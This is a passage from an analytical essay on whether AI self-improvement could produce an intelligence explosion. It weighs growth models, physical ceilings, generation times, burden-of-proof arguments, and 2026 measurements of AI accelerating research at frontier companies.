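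Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed on whether computing power would be a bottleneck. Researchers can already extrapolate from some very small experiments, but these may reveal little about what works at larger scales. Training data could become another bottleneck, because the supply of internet text is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. In mathematics and programming, however, models can learn from their own attempts because a computer can check the results. The same is partly true of AI research. Progress in biology may depend more on slow and expensive physical experiments.

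### Adding chips and the wider economy

The bottleneck in experiments is most severe if computing power is fixed. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, drop that assumption. Their model adds feedback between fields of research. For example, better software can help design better chips, and better chips can run more AI researchers and experiments. The model also includes an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research.

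Growth becomes explosive if the combined strength of these loops is greater than the drag from diminishing returns. A simplified version with only software and chips shows how the loops add up. Suppose AI does all software research and a share f of chip research, and σ between human and AI work on chips is 1. Progress accelerates if:

r for software + f × (r for chips) > 1

The chess data gave an r of 0.825 for software, too low for an explosion through software alone. The record for chips gave an r of about 5. If AI does 5% of chip research, that adds 0.25 and brings the total to 1.075, just enough for an explosion. With the lower estimate of 2.5, based on Intel's research, the total is 0.95 and progress slows. A small contribution from a second field can therefore be enough for an explosion, but only if the estimates for both fields are reliable. The chip figures may also overstate what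 AI labour could achieve without more laboratories and equipment.

Davidson and colleagues ran a simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress. With software research fully automated and other sectors 5% automated, it reached a singularity within six years. This is striking because most of the simulated economy remains far from full automation. But the model is simple, and the six-year figure depends on those trends continuing.

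If human and AI work on chips were complements, automating a fixed 5% of the work would soon stop helping, because the 95% left to humans would become a bottleneck. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks don't overturn their result as long as automation advances fast enough. Aghion and colleagues likewise distinguish a single burst of automation from a continuing process. But Chan and colleagues point out that nobody has good data on which tasks will remain hard to automate or how much those tasks will hold back the others.

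In an earlier, non-mathematical analysis, Forethought estimated the chance that each feedback loop alone could sustain accelerating progress at about 50% for software, about 65% for improvements in chip technology, and about 80% for increased chip production. These figures are judgements, but their order makes sense. More chips directly relieve the shortage of computing power, though they take much longer to produce than new software.

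The wider economy could also weaken the feedback. Aghion and colleagues describe a case where machines do the first stage of each invention but people must complete the second. If machines make the next invention possible almost immediately, the current one becomes obsolete before anyone can profit from finishing it, so people stop doing the work. This matters less for a company that automates both stages, or one that mainly wants better AI for its own use.

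### How low is the ceiling?

Thorstad is right that one permanent bottleneck would eventually end the acceleration if nothing can replace the missing input. But a limit on the speed of research doesn't limit how far it can go. Suppose a bottleneck keeps software progress from ever exceeding ten times the pace of a fixed human staff. If that staff would take 47 years to raise efficiency a thousandfold, as in an earlier example, AI systems working at that limit would take under five. If ideas become harder to find at a faster rate, the staff would take 122 years and the AI systems about 12.

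Growth slows throughout both cases, so neither fits a strong singularity hypothesis that requires sustained acceleration. Both could still produce enormous changes within Chalmers's timescale of decades if gains in software efficiency brought comparable gains in intelligence. A bottleneck that allowed only twice the human pace would damage Chalmers's conclusion much more, since the same rises would take about 23 and 61 years.

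Neither Chalmers nor Bostrom examines which of these situations AI research is in. Chalmers treats the capacity to design intelligent systems as a single quantity that rises with intelligence. But a machine a hundred times better at inventing experiments may not make progress a hundred times faster if it has the same computers to run them on. Bostrom's equation can represent a bottleneck as rising recalcitrance, but his reasons for expecting low recalcitrance don't show that a laboratory could get around a shortage of experiments.

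Thorstad's objection succeeds on this point against both arguments as they stand. It is weaker as a prediction that growth will slow early, because he doesn't show which bottleneck would be permanent or how low a ceiling it would impose. Limits on mining and manufacturing could hold back hardware without stopping rapid progress in software. The need for large experiments is a stronger candidate, since it could limit even fully automated software research. But the best available data support opposite conclusions about whether better research can replace large experiments.

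## Could improvement really run away, or would time and physics cap it?

Thorstad's fourth objection is that rapid growth in nature ends when it runs into physical laws or uses up a finite resource, and that the same will happen with AI. His example is Moore's law, which many forecasters expect to end this decade. Packing more transistors into the same area means putting more energy through it, which is expensive and eventually overheats the chip. New chip factories cost billions of dollars, so companies are finding it harder to meet their targets by spending more. The transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as a typical atom. Smaller ones are harder to make, and quantum effects may interfere with them.

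Thorstad accepts that engineers may find ways around some of these limits, but he expects growth to slow while they look, and perhaps afterwards.

This is a good reason to think a ceiling exists, which hardly anyone denies. Chalmers accepts that most feedback loops in nature run short of energy or some other resource, but he thinks foreseeable energy supplies would last for many generations of machines, and his argument needs only a finite number. The important question is therefore how high the ceiling is. A ceiling at twice the human level would prevent an intelligence explosion, whereas one at a million times the human level would end it only long after machines had surpassed humans.

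### How high is the ceiling?

Thorstad doesn't estimate its height. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) offers rough figures for how much further effective compute could rise:

| Source of improvement | Room left |
|---|---|
| Better software | about a trillionfold |
| Better chips of the present kind | about 200-fold |
| Better chips of any ordinary kind | about three millionfold |
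| More chips, powered by solar energy collected on Earth | about 300,000-fold |
| More chips, powered by all the Sun's energy | a billionfold more |

The figure of three million comes from Landauer's limit, the minimum energy an ordinary computer needs to erase one bit of information. A joule is enough for about 3 × 10^20 erasures. If each arithmetic operation takes about ten erasures, a perfect chip could do 3 × 10^19 operations per joule, compared with about 10^13 today.

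These figures support Thorstad's view of existing chip technology. A 200-fold improvement is fewer than eight doublings, which would take about fifteen years at the pace of Moore's law. But the figures leave much more room for improvement with other kinds of chip, and his examples of physical limits have little bearing on software.

The software figure is also the least certain. Forethought assumed that GPT-6 would take 10^29 operations to train, whereas a human brain performs about 10^24 in a lifetime of learning. That suggests room for a 100,000-fold improvement just to match the brain. Forethought then multiplied this by between 10^4 and 10^10, because brains learn from poor data and evolution didn't design them perfectly. If a comparable AI needed only 10^26 operations, the same reasoning would leave room for a billionfold improvement instead of a trillionfold one. That is still far above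 a thousandfold, though a billionfold rise in effective compute need not raise intelligence by the same factor.

Progress might also stop well below these limits. Ord lists several lower ceilings:

- Silicon chips may reach their best possible design while other hardware could do much better.
- Neural networks may do the same, if some other kind of algorithm could make better use of the same computing power.
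- The available training data may lack the information needed to learn some skills, especially knowledge that people can't easily put into words.
- The AI that starts the process may have flaws that stop its successors early.

Even a perfect reasoner would still have to do experiments and could not predict chaotic systems far ahead. Ord warns against assuming that an explosion would continue until it produced such a reasoner. The limits he lists make an early plateau more believable than physical limits alone do, but he doesn't say how high any of them is. A sceptic who relies on one has to show that it is low.

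### Solomonoff and Moravec

Growth also depends on how long each round of improvement takes. In the early models, the rounds could get shorter without limit. In 1985, computing costs were halving about every four years. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, reasoned that once there were as many artificial computer scientists as human ones, costs would halve every two years. In Ord's simplified version of the model, each doubling of computing speed also doubles the speed of the artificial researchers. The doublings then take two years, one year, half a year and so on, so computing speed reaches infinity in four years, as in Chalmers's extreme case.

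Solomonoff's own equations are a little different. In them, c is the size of the research community (humans and machines), x is the computing power that a dollar buys, and R is the yearly spending on artificial researchers. Both c and x start at 1.

rate of change of c = R × x

growth rate of x = 0.173 × c

The constant 0.173 makes x double every four years while c is 1. Cheaper computing buys more artificial researchers, who make computing cheaper still. If R is 1, a year's spending at the starting price buys machines equal to the whole human community, and c reaches infinity in about four and a half years. With a tenth of that budget it takes about 11 years, and with a hundredth it takes about 21 and a half, so a 99% cut adds only 17 years.

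Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that the equations would break down, but he thought the community could grow at least a hundredfold in the 11-year case. Even with a community a hundred times as large, his equations imply that the price of computing would halve every two weeks. As he acknowledged, costs had kept falling only because engineers introduced radically new technologies, such as the transistor and the integrated circuit. It is hard to see how anyone could develop a new kind of chip and build the factories for it in two weeks.

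In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999), the roboticist Hans Moravec asked how much of this acceleration the argument needs. He supposed that computers produce knowledge and knowledge improves computers. If total computing power rises in proportion to knowledge, growth is only exponential. If it rises with the square of knowledge, growth reaches infinity at a finite date. The second case is plausible because knowledge might increase both the power of each computer and the number of computers.

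In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003), Moravec calculated how much longer growth takes to reach infinity as the exponent in the growth equation falls towards 1. From the same starting pace, it takes one unit of time if the exponent is 2, ten units if it is 1.1, and a hundred units if it is 1.01.

### What changes when improvement comes in rounds

Moravec's equations, like the growth equation used throughout this debate, assume that every gain feeds back instantly. Ord points out that real feedback always involves a delay. When a microphone picks up its own speaker from 30 metres away, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to arrive, so the volume rises in steps. That delay is too short to matter much, but a round of AI improvement may take months or years. Ord calls the length of one round the generation time.

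Suppose each generation of AI takes three months and adds the square of the AI's current ability. Starting from 1, ability rises to 2, then 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. It passes three million after fifteen months but stays finite at every date, because any finite period contains only finitely many generations and each adds a finite amount. If the same rule is applied continuously, ability reaches infinity after three months, when it has only doubled in the version with separate generations.

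No gain per round, however large, can change this. To reach infinity by a certain date, the AI must complete infinitely many rounds by then, so the generation times must add up to a finite total. Ord calls this the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher whose paradoxes divide a finite journey into infinitely many steps. The gains must also add up to infinity, but they can shrink from round to round.

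Ord compares two processes to show how sharp the condition is. In the first, the nth round takes 1/n years and multiplies ability, A, by 2^A. In the second, the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to ability. The first process never reaches infinite ability at any finite date, despite its enormous gains, because its total time, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … years, grows without limit. The second process does reach infinity, even with tiny gains, because its infinitely many rounds take only about 101 years in total.

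But if both processes start with an ability of 1, after 25 months the one that never reaches infinity has an ability that is a 620-digit number, while the one that does reach infinity is only at about 3. So whether growth is singular is a poor guide to how much to worry about it in the near future.

AI companies work on many improvements at once, so gains might arrive almost continuously instead of in separate rounds. Ord shows that ability still can't become infinite in a finite time if there is a fixed delay before each gain speeds up progress. Suppose today's rate of progress depends on how able AI systems were three months ago. Progress over the next three months then depends on levels of ability already reached, which are finite, so that progress is finite too. The same reasoning applies to every later period.

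Ord concludes that if growth is super-exponential, it will probably not be singular (reaching infinity in a finite time). Super-exponential growth that stays finite is a narrow special case in the usual continuous models, but it is the normal result when improvement happens in rounds, because the time each round takes is very unlikely to shrink all the way to zero. This seems right, and it applies to all the models in which an r above 1 produces hyperbolic growth. Those models can still be accurate until they imply rounds shorter than anyone can achieve.

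### Must each generation train from scratch?

The shortest possible generation time depends on what the AI is improving. In Ord's examples, it is decades for a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips, months for a better way of training models, and seconds for changes to the software that surrounds a model and gives it tools. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* likewise finds that delays are shortest for software and longest for building chip factories.

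Ord doubts that the quickest loops by themselves could sustain an explosion. An AI that keeps rewriting the software around an unchanged model would probably soon run out of useful changes. Larger improvements often require a new model, and training one can take months.

However, better algorithms also make training more efficient. Ord discusses a proposal by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson in which each generation of AI shortens the training of the next. If the first training run took three months and each later run took half as long as the one before, all the runs together would take six months. Training time would then delay an explosion but not prevent it.

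The table below adds training time to Chan and colleagues' figures for fully automated research, in which the first doubling of software efficiency takes 4.5 months and each later one takes less time than the last. It assumes that every doubling requires a new training run, which starts when the research for that doubling is finished.

| Length of training runs | First ten doublings | After that |
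|---|---|---|
| No training needed | 17.5 months | Infinity at about 19 months |
| 3 months, then halving each time | 23.5 months | Infinity at about 25 months |
| 3 months, then halving to a minimum of 1 month | 30 months | Doubling time approaches 1 month |
| Always 3 months | 47.5 months | Doubling time approaches 3 months |

Even in the slowest case, software becomes a thousand times more efficient in about four years. The time retraining takes is a strong objection to an explosion within days or weeks, but a weak objection to one within a decade.

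The table probably overstates some delays, because researchers can work on the next model while the current one trains, combine several improvements in one run, and make some improvements without retraining. But its assumption that companies would use better algorithms to shorten their training runs is too optimistic. Companies could instead train a more capable model in the same three months, and they have often preferred bigger models.

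### From human speed to machine speed

Ord thinks it plausible that each round would improve AI by a roughly constant percentage, while the rounds themselves got shorter until they reached some minimum length. Progress would then go through four phases:

1. Humans do the research, and AI improves exponentially at a human pace.
2. AI takes over more of the work and the rounds get shorter, so the growth rate rises. This is the super-exponential phase.
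3. The rounds reach their minimum length, and growth is exponential again, but at a much faster machine pace.
4. AI approaches one of the ceilings, and growth flattens out.

In this account, growth stops accelerating once rounds reach their minimum length, and it stops altogether at a later ceiling. This counts against Thorstad's strong hypothesis if the hypothesis requires the percentage growth rate to keep rising, because the rate rises only in the second phase. Growth in the third phase could still be enormous. At 10% a round, a hundredfold rise takes 49 rounds. If the minimum is three months, 49 rounds take about 12 years, well within Chalmers's "decades". If it is a week, they take less than a year. For Bostrom's fast take-off, the 49 rounds would have to fit into a few days, leaving an hour or two for each.

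The four phases are only a sketch. If each round added a fixed amount instead of a fixed percentage, growth in the third phase would be linear. AI might also reach a ceiling before the rounds got much shorter, in which case the machine-speed phase would never happen.

### What measurements cannot settle

Ord shows that measuring returns over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out singular growth, which is awkward for both sides. Whether growth reaches infinity depends on the whole future course of the process, and returns could later strengthen or weaken. Measurements settle the question only if we assume that one formula will keep holding, as the usual growth models do.

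Even if one formula held, it might be impossible to measure it accurately enough to tell whether growth would run away. If one unit of time in Moravec's equation is a year, an exponent of exactly 1 gives a thousandfold rise in ability in 6.9 years, and ability never reaches infinity. With an exponent of 1.01, the same rise takes 6.7 years, and ability reaches infinity after a hundred. No existing measure of AI ability could reliably detect a difference that small.

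This strengthens Thorstad's objection to Chalmers's example of Turing. Even many better examples could not show that the proportionality thesis would hold for future generations of machines.

Bostrom has the same difficulty, because we can't infer returns beyond the range of the data from even forty years of steady improvement in chips. Generation time is another problem for his eighteen-month illustration. In it, the first doubling of intelligence after the crossover takes 7.5 months, but the third takes only 2.7 months. If each round took three months and no round could more than double intelligence, growth would fall behind his curve before intelligence had risen eightfold.

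Observations of diminishing returns don't justify Thorstad's claim that the falsity of the singularity hypothesis "should be uncontroversial". The decline in chip research productivity and the below-threshold estimate of r for chess were both measured over a limited range. They can't show that growth won't pick up again, just as a period of rapid growth can't show that it will continue. Thorstad can still fairly say that his opponents have not proved their case.

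Measurements are still useful. Ord counts returns above the threshold as some evidence for an explosion and returns below it as some evidence against. He also suggests watching whether returns are rising or falling, and how far companies can shorten their generation times, which he thinks governments might require them to report. His result concerns only growth to infinity, so people could in principle observe a thousandfold rise as it happened, though perhaps too late to do much about it.

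Progress also would not have to accelerate for long to be dangerous. Ord warns that a constant tenfold speed-up would be enough, even if the growth curve otherwise kept its shape. AI would then make a decade's worth of progress every year, while safety researchers, company boards and governments might work no faster than before. A company three months behind its rival would trail by as much progress as now takes two and a half years.

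## Is AI research already speeding itself up enough to accelerate?

Chalmers and Bostrom wrote before any AI did AI research, so they had to argue from Turing's talents and the history of computer chips. AI systems now do much of the work inside the companies that build them, and researchers can measure part of the feedback loop directly. These measurements can indicate whether the feedback is strong enough today for progress to keep accelerating without outside help, but, as Ord showed, they cannot establish what returns will be many generations from now.

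### What the companies have disclosed

The most detailed figures come from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase in May, up from low single digits at the start of 2025. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which reports that in March 2026 AI did 1% of the research and development work with people supervising it only at a high level, and that by August this share had reached 26%. OpenAI and Google have said that their staff use AI in nearly all research and development work, but they gave no comparable percentages.

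These figures measure how much of the work AI does, but progress need not speed up in proportion. If a team spends most of its time checking code, handing four-fifths of the writing to AI may let it finish only a little sooner. Anthropic says that human code review has already become a bottleneck. AI also does work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that greatly reduced one type of error. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them, but Anthropic would never have assigned anyone to the job, so it did not save four years of work.

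Anthropic also tested whether Claude can choose what to do next, a task that people may keep doing for longer. It asked various models to suggest a next step at 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the work turned out, judged the best model's suggestion better than the researcher's 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 51% for the best model the previous November. But in 127 other cases, where the researcher had chosen well, the models did better only about 20% of the time. So the models are getting better at avoiding some human mistakes, but these results are not evidence that they have better judgement than the researchers overall.

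### From more code to faster progress

In the second quarter of 2026, a typical Anthropic engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a July note, METR (2026) calculated the effect on total research output if each line were worth as much as before. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, their output would rise by a factor of the square root of eight, or about 2.8, under a standard economic model.

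Anthropic's staff gave a higher estimate. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research employees, the median answer was that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview, then the company's strongest model, as they would have without any AI. Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower. People often overestimate how much AI helps them. In a survey of technical workers published in May, METR (2026) found that the median respondent said AI made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR's own employees, who knew about this problem, gave the lowest estimates of value.

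Even if researchers really became four times as productive, progress would not be four times as fast, because they would still share the same computers. Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress would take a gain roughly ten times as large as the one it observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this, guessing that researchers working about five times as fast would be enough.

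METR has since tried to measure the pace of progress itself. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, and published their findings in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI ability into one score. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration.

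This is the most direct evidence so far that the loop is working, but outsiders can't check much of it because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Lorica (2026) also points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other reasonable analyses give results from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that including models from other companies gives 1.4. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers.

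The doubling alone would not show that AI was responsible. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* describes a similar acceleration in April 2024, when AI still wrote very little of Anthropic's code. That acceleration roughly coincided with the rise of models that reason at length before answering. The case for feedback therefore depends on METR's judgement about the 80%. If that judgement is roughly right, Anthropic overestimated the gain needed to double the pace.

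### How strong the feedback has to be

A pace that has doubled may simply stay there. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether progress would go on accelerating if the number of researchers, the amount of computing power and every other outside input stopped growing. They call this self-sustaining acceleration. It happens if three quantities multiply to more than 1:

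returns to research × effect of capability on research × effect of algorithms on capability > 1

The returns to research are the r in the earlier growth models. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that research effort and algorithmic efficiency (how little computing power it takes to train a model to a given level) have both roughly tripled every year, which gives an r of 1. They measure capability with the Epoch index, on which a doubling of algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points.

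Nobody has measured the effect of capability on research, so Cunningham and colleagues work out how large it would have to be for AI research to accelerate. With an r of 1, the 4.5 points gained from one doubling of efficiency must double effective research effort, which is the amount of research the same staff and hardware get done. That requires a gain of about 15% per point, compounded continuously. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would be at the threshold if switching to the newer model made its research 15% more productive.

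They estimate that each point has actually made research about 9% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI made engineers any faster. The 9% figure assumes that research has since become four times as productive, as Anthropic's employees estimated. To reach the threshold, the same 16 points would have had to make research almost twelve times as productive.

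Feedback below the threshold still speeds up progress. With a gain of 9% per point, a 1% improvement in algorithms makes models good enough to help find a further 0.59%, which leads to another 0.34%, and so on, for a total of about 2.4%. This is like Fermi's pile with k below 1, where each neutron leads to a few more before the chain dies out. A steady supply of neutrons from outside would keep such a pile running at a higher level, and growth in staff and hardware does the same for AI research. The table shows how much faster algorithmic progress would eventually be with AI's help than without it, if outside inputs kept growing at the same rate and nothing else changed.

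| Gain in research effort per point | Eventual pace of algorithmic progress |
|---|---|
| 5% | 1.5 times |
| 9% | 2.4 times |
| 12% | 4.5 times |
| 14% | 11 times |
| More than about 15% | Keeps accelerating |

METR's finding that the pace of progress has roughly doubled is therefore compatible with feedback well below the threshold. The table also shows that the threshold is not a sharp turning point. Feedback just below it could eventually speed up progress tenfold, a rate Ord considered dangerous even without further acceleration, although the full effect would take a long time to build up.

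### How far to trust the 9%

Cunningham and colleagues call the calculation rough, and several of its inputs could be badly wrong. The fourfold gain is probably too high, and it measures only what employees produce, while research also depends on computing power for experiments. Both problems suggest the true average is below 9%. The figures also describe different models, since the employees were asked about Mythos Preview and the 16 points are for Opus 4.8.

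However, 9% is an average over more than a year in which AI became much more useful for research. If the first 8 points brought no benefit and the last 8 brought the whole fourfold gain, each recent point would have been worth about 17%, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is likely rising, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

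The threshold is uncertain too. They assume that algorithmic efficiency triples every year, but they cite other estimates from 1.5-fold to tenfold. If efficiency rises 2.5-fold a year and research effort still triples, the threshold is about 18%. If efficiency rises tenfold, the threshold falls to about 7%, and the estimated 9% is already above it. The calculation also divides one growth rate by the other, the same quick method that gave such a misleading result for Stockfish.

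So the calculation is a reason to doubt that the loop was self-sustaining on average between early 2025 and mid-2026, but it can't show that the loop is still below the threshold.

### Better algorithms or more computing power?

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (4 December 2026) that better algorithms have accounted for most of the growth in capabilities in recent years. A Chinese news report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), quotes Sam McCandlish, the company's chief architect, as saying that people tend to overestimate how much computing power Anthropic uses, and that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train.

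This matters for the threshold because researchers usually estimate algorithmic progress by working out how much of the rise in capability came from larger training runs and attributing the rest to algorithms. If they have overestimated how fast the training runs grew, they have underestimated algorithmic progress, and the threshold should be lower than 15%. But research effort may also have grown faster than Cunningham and colleagues assumed, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing power used to run AI coding tools had grown a hundredfold in six months. Nobody outside the companies can say which of these opposing effects on the threshold is larger.

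Kaplan's account weakens the objection that progress depends mainly on building more chips. If most of the gains come from algorithms, AI systems could contribute to them without waiting for new factories. However, Kaplan also calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, and researchers found these algorithms while their computing power was growing rapidly. Some improvements also work well only in very large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms stop helping once they need more hardware than is available for training, so capability would reach a ceiling if hardware stayed fixed.

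A sharp acceleration also appears in figures OpenAI has released for the pretraining loss of its models, a measure of how badly a model predicts text before the later stages of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) finds that this loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. This doesn't mean OpenAI's research is seven times as fast, because larger training runs also reduce the loss, and OpenAI measured it only on text from its own codebase. A METR employee quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says that more efficient use of computing power seems to be a very large part of the acceleration in AI research, which fits Kaplan's account.

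### Narrow progress and growth spurts

Even if the loop became self-sustaining, the resulting progress might be narrow. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the capabilities that help improve algorithms from the broader ones that matter to the economy. Only the first kind has to feed back into AI research for the loop to sustain itself. AI could therefore keep getting better at improving its own code, and perhaps at mathematics and programming in general, while improving much more slowly at work whose results are hard to check. Chalmers allowed for this possibility when he separated the self-amplifying capacity G from the capacity H that we care about. The measurements so far mostly concern G.

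The acceleration might also be a temporary "growth spurt". Suppose training a model splits its computing power equally between two processes, and AI can improve only one of them. As in Thorstad's bottleneck argument, training as a whole could then become at most twice as efficient. Growth would look self-sustaining for a while and then stall, unless AI learned to improve the other process too. A spurt could also end because a process reached its limit. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed.

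Some of Anthropic's most impressive results are the kind that could produce a spurt. The company regularly asks Claude to speed up the code that trains a small AI model. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast, and in April 2026 Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. But Anthropic warns that the size of the gain depends on how inefficient the original code was, and that real training would not speed up by as much.

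Another experiment was closer to open-ended research. Anthropic gave a team of Claude agents the problem of using a weak AI model to supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had spent about a week on it and closed 23% of the gap between the weak model's performance and the best the strong model could do. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing power. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and how to score the results. The solution also did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models. The experiment is good evidence that AI can do research when success is easy to measure, but much weaker evidence that it can do research when people don't yet know what to measure.

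### What researchers expect

Chan and colleagues conclude that AI has not yet raised productivity enough to trigger an intelligence explosion, but that newer systems are probably getting close. They rely on Cunningham and colleagues for this conclusion, so it is not a separate measurement. They also extrapolate from the growing length of tasks that AI can complete, and estimate that by mid-2028 AI could be doing research projects that take people several months.

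They say better answers would require data that only the AI companies have. To estimate r properly, one would need to know how a leading company divides its research budget among staff, experiments and running AI systems that do research, and nobody has published this. There is also no direct evidence of how much long training runs would slow automated research.

Forecasts differ widely, partly because they are about different events. In August 2025, METR asked a panel how likely it was that the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029. The median expert said 20%, and the median superforecaster (someone with an exceptional record of predicting events) said 8%. In May 2026, Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI would be able to build its own successor without human help. Clark's forecast could come true without an intelligence explosion, because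 fully automated research can still slow down if r is below 1.

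## Who bears the burden of proof, and how much growth does the worry need?

With forecasts this far apart, a lot depends on how likely an intelligence explosion seemed before anyone had measured anything. Thorstad's first objection, that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, is about this prior probability.

Thorstad interprets the slogan in terms of prior probability, the probability a claim deserves before we consider the particular evidence for it. An extraordinary claim has a low prior probability, so it needs strong evidence to become credible. Defenders need to do more than show that the growth is physically possible, that nothing rules it out, or that a few considerations point towards it. Until they do, he thinks we should give the hypothesis a low probability.

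### Where the low starting point comes from

As a rule about evidence, this is correct. It follows from Bayes' theorem, the standard formula for updating probabilities:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × strength of the evidence

The strength of the evidence is how many times more likely we would be to see it if the claim were true than if it were false. The table shows how probable an intelligence explosion becomes, given the evidence, for four starting probabilities.

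| Starting probability | After evidence of strength 3 | Strength 10 | Strength 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 1% | 9% |
| 1% | 3% | 9% | 50% |
| 10% | 25% | 53% | 92% |
| 30% | 56% | 81% | 98% |

Two people who agree that the evidence has a strength of 10 can therefore end up with probabilities of 1% and 53%. The strength of the measurements from 2025 and 2026 is probably closer to 3 than to 100. We would expect the pace of AI progress to double before an explosion, but we would also expect that from feedback that soon levels off. With evidence this modest, people's conclusions depend largely on the probabilities they started with.

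Thorstad wrote about the principle at more length in a 2023 blog post, *Epistemics*. His main example is Robin Hanson, who gave substantial weight to the idea that some of the most dramatic UFO sightings were of real devices belonging to secret groups, on Earth or elsewhere. Thorstad asks why this deserves more belief than ghosts or Bigfoot. A low starting probability is easy to justify here, because people have reported paranormal events for centuries and the usual explanation is that someone made a mistake. Thorstad also counts expectations of rapid AI growth as extraordinary claims. A low starting probability is harder to justify for those, because there is no comparable record of AI systems taking over their own research and then stalling.

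Thorstad relies instead on the general record of growth. Rapid growth usually flattens out, and forecasts that assume otherwise tend to fail, as the forecast of infinite population did. This is a reason to start with a low prior for sustained rapid growth. However, in most of those cases the thing that grew did not do research into its own growth. The clearest exception is world population and output, whose growth accelerated for thousands of years as more people had more ideas. If we compare AI only with processes that have this kind of feedback, sustained acceleration no longer looks so rare, but one example is a very small sample, and that acceleration was slow and eventually stopped.

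A defender can add that no earlier process had a workforce that could copy itself. But a new kind of process might stall too, so novelty helps the defender only if there is also reason to think that copying would outpace the rising difficulty of research. The case for that depends on estimates of r.

A starting probability can draw on both comparisons. Suppose it would be 0.1% based on the general record of growth and 20% based on the comparison that accounts for copying. Someone who thinks each is equally likely to be the right guide should start at about 10%. To start at 1%, they would have to give the second comparison less than 5% of the weight. The 20% is only an illustration, and a sceptic could argue for something much lower. But a very low starting point requires confidence that a workforce of copies makes little difference, and Thorstad's appeal to the rarity of such growth doesn't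 justify that confidence.

Another way to judge whether a claim is extraordinary is to ask what most experts think. The software developer Hal Finney, whom Thorstad's post quotes, took the principle to mean that we need a high degree of justification for departing from the majority view. By that standard, the hypothesis isn't very extraordinary. Thorstad's own 2022 working paper cites a 2016 survey of researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that superintelligence would follow within two years of human-level AI. More than half gave a weakened form of the argument for an explosion more than a 40% chance of being correct. Such guesses aren't strong evidence, and superintelligence within two years isn't quite the same as sustained acceleration. Still, they make it hard to dismiss the idea as a fringe belief.

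### From unproven to improbable

Even if Thorstad is right that neither Chalmers nor Bostrom gives good reasons to expect an explosion, that doesn't show an explosion is improbable, just as a bad argument that it will rain tomorrow doesn't make a dry day likely.

After criticising Chalmers and Bostrom, Thorstad says it would be inappropriate to place "substantial confidence" in the singularity hypothesis. A few pages later, while discussing the consequences, he moves to a different conclusion when he writes "If I am right that the singularity hypothesis is improbable". Someone who puts the chance at 15% doesn't have substantial confidence in the hypothesis, but wouldn't dismiss it.

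The extraordinary-claims principle connects the two statements. If the arguments for the hypothesis fail, its probability stays about where it started, whether that was 1% or 15%.

Thorstad could correctly answer that his other four objections also lower the probability, but he can't use them all at full strength after starting from a low probability. Growth usually flattens because easy improvements run out, some input becomes scarce, or the process reaches a physical limit. A low starting probability based on how often growth flattens already accounts for those causes. If someone starts at 1% for that reason and then halves the probability for each of the four objections, they reach about 0.06%, but they have counted much of the same evidence twice. The objections should lower the estimate further only where they show that AI research is worse placed to sustain growth than the typical growing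 process.

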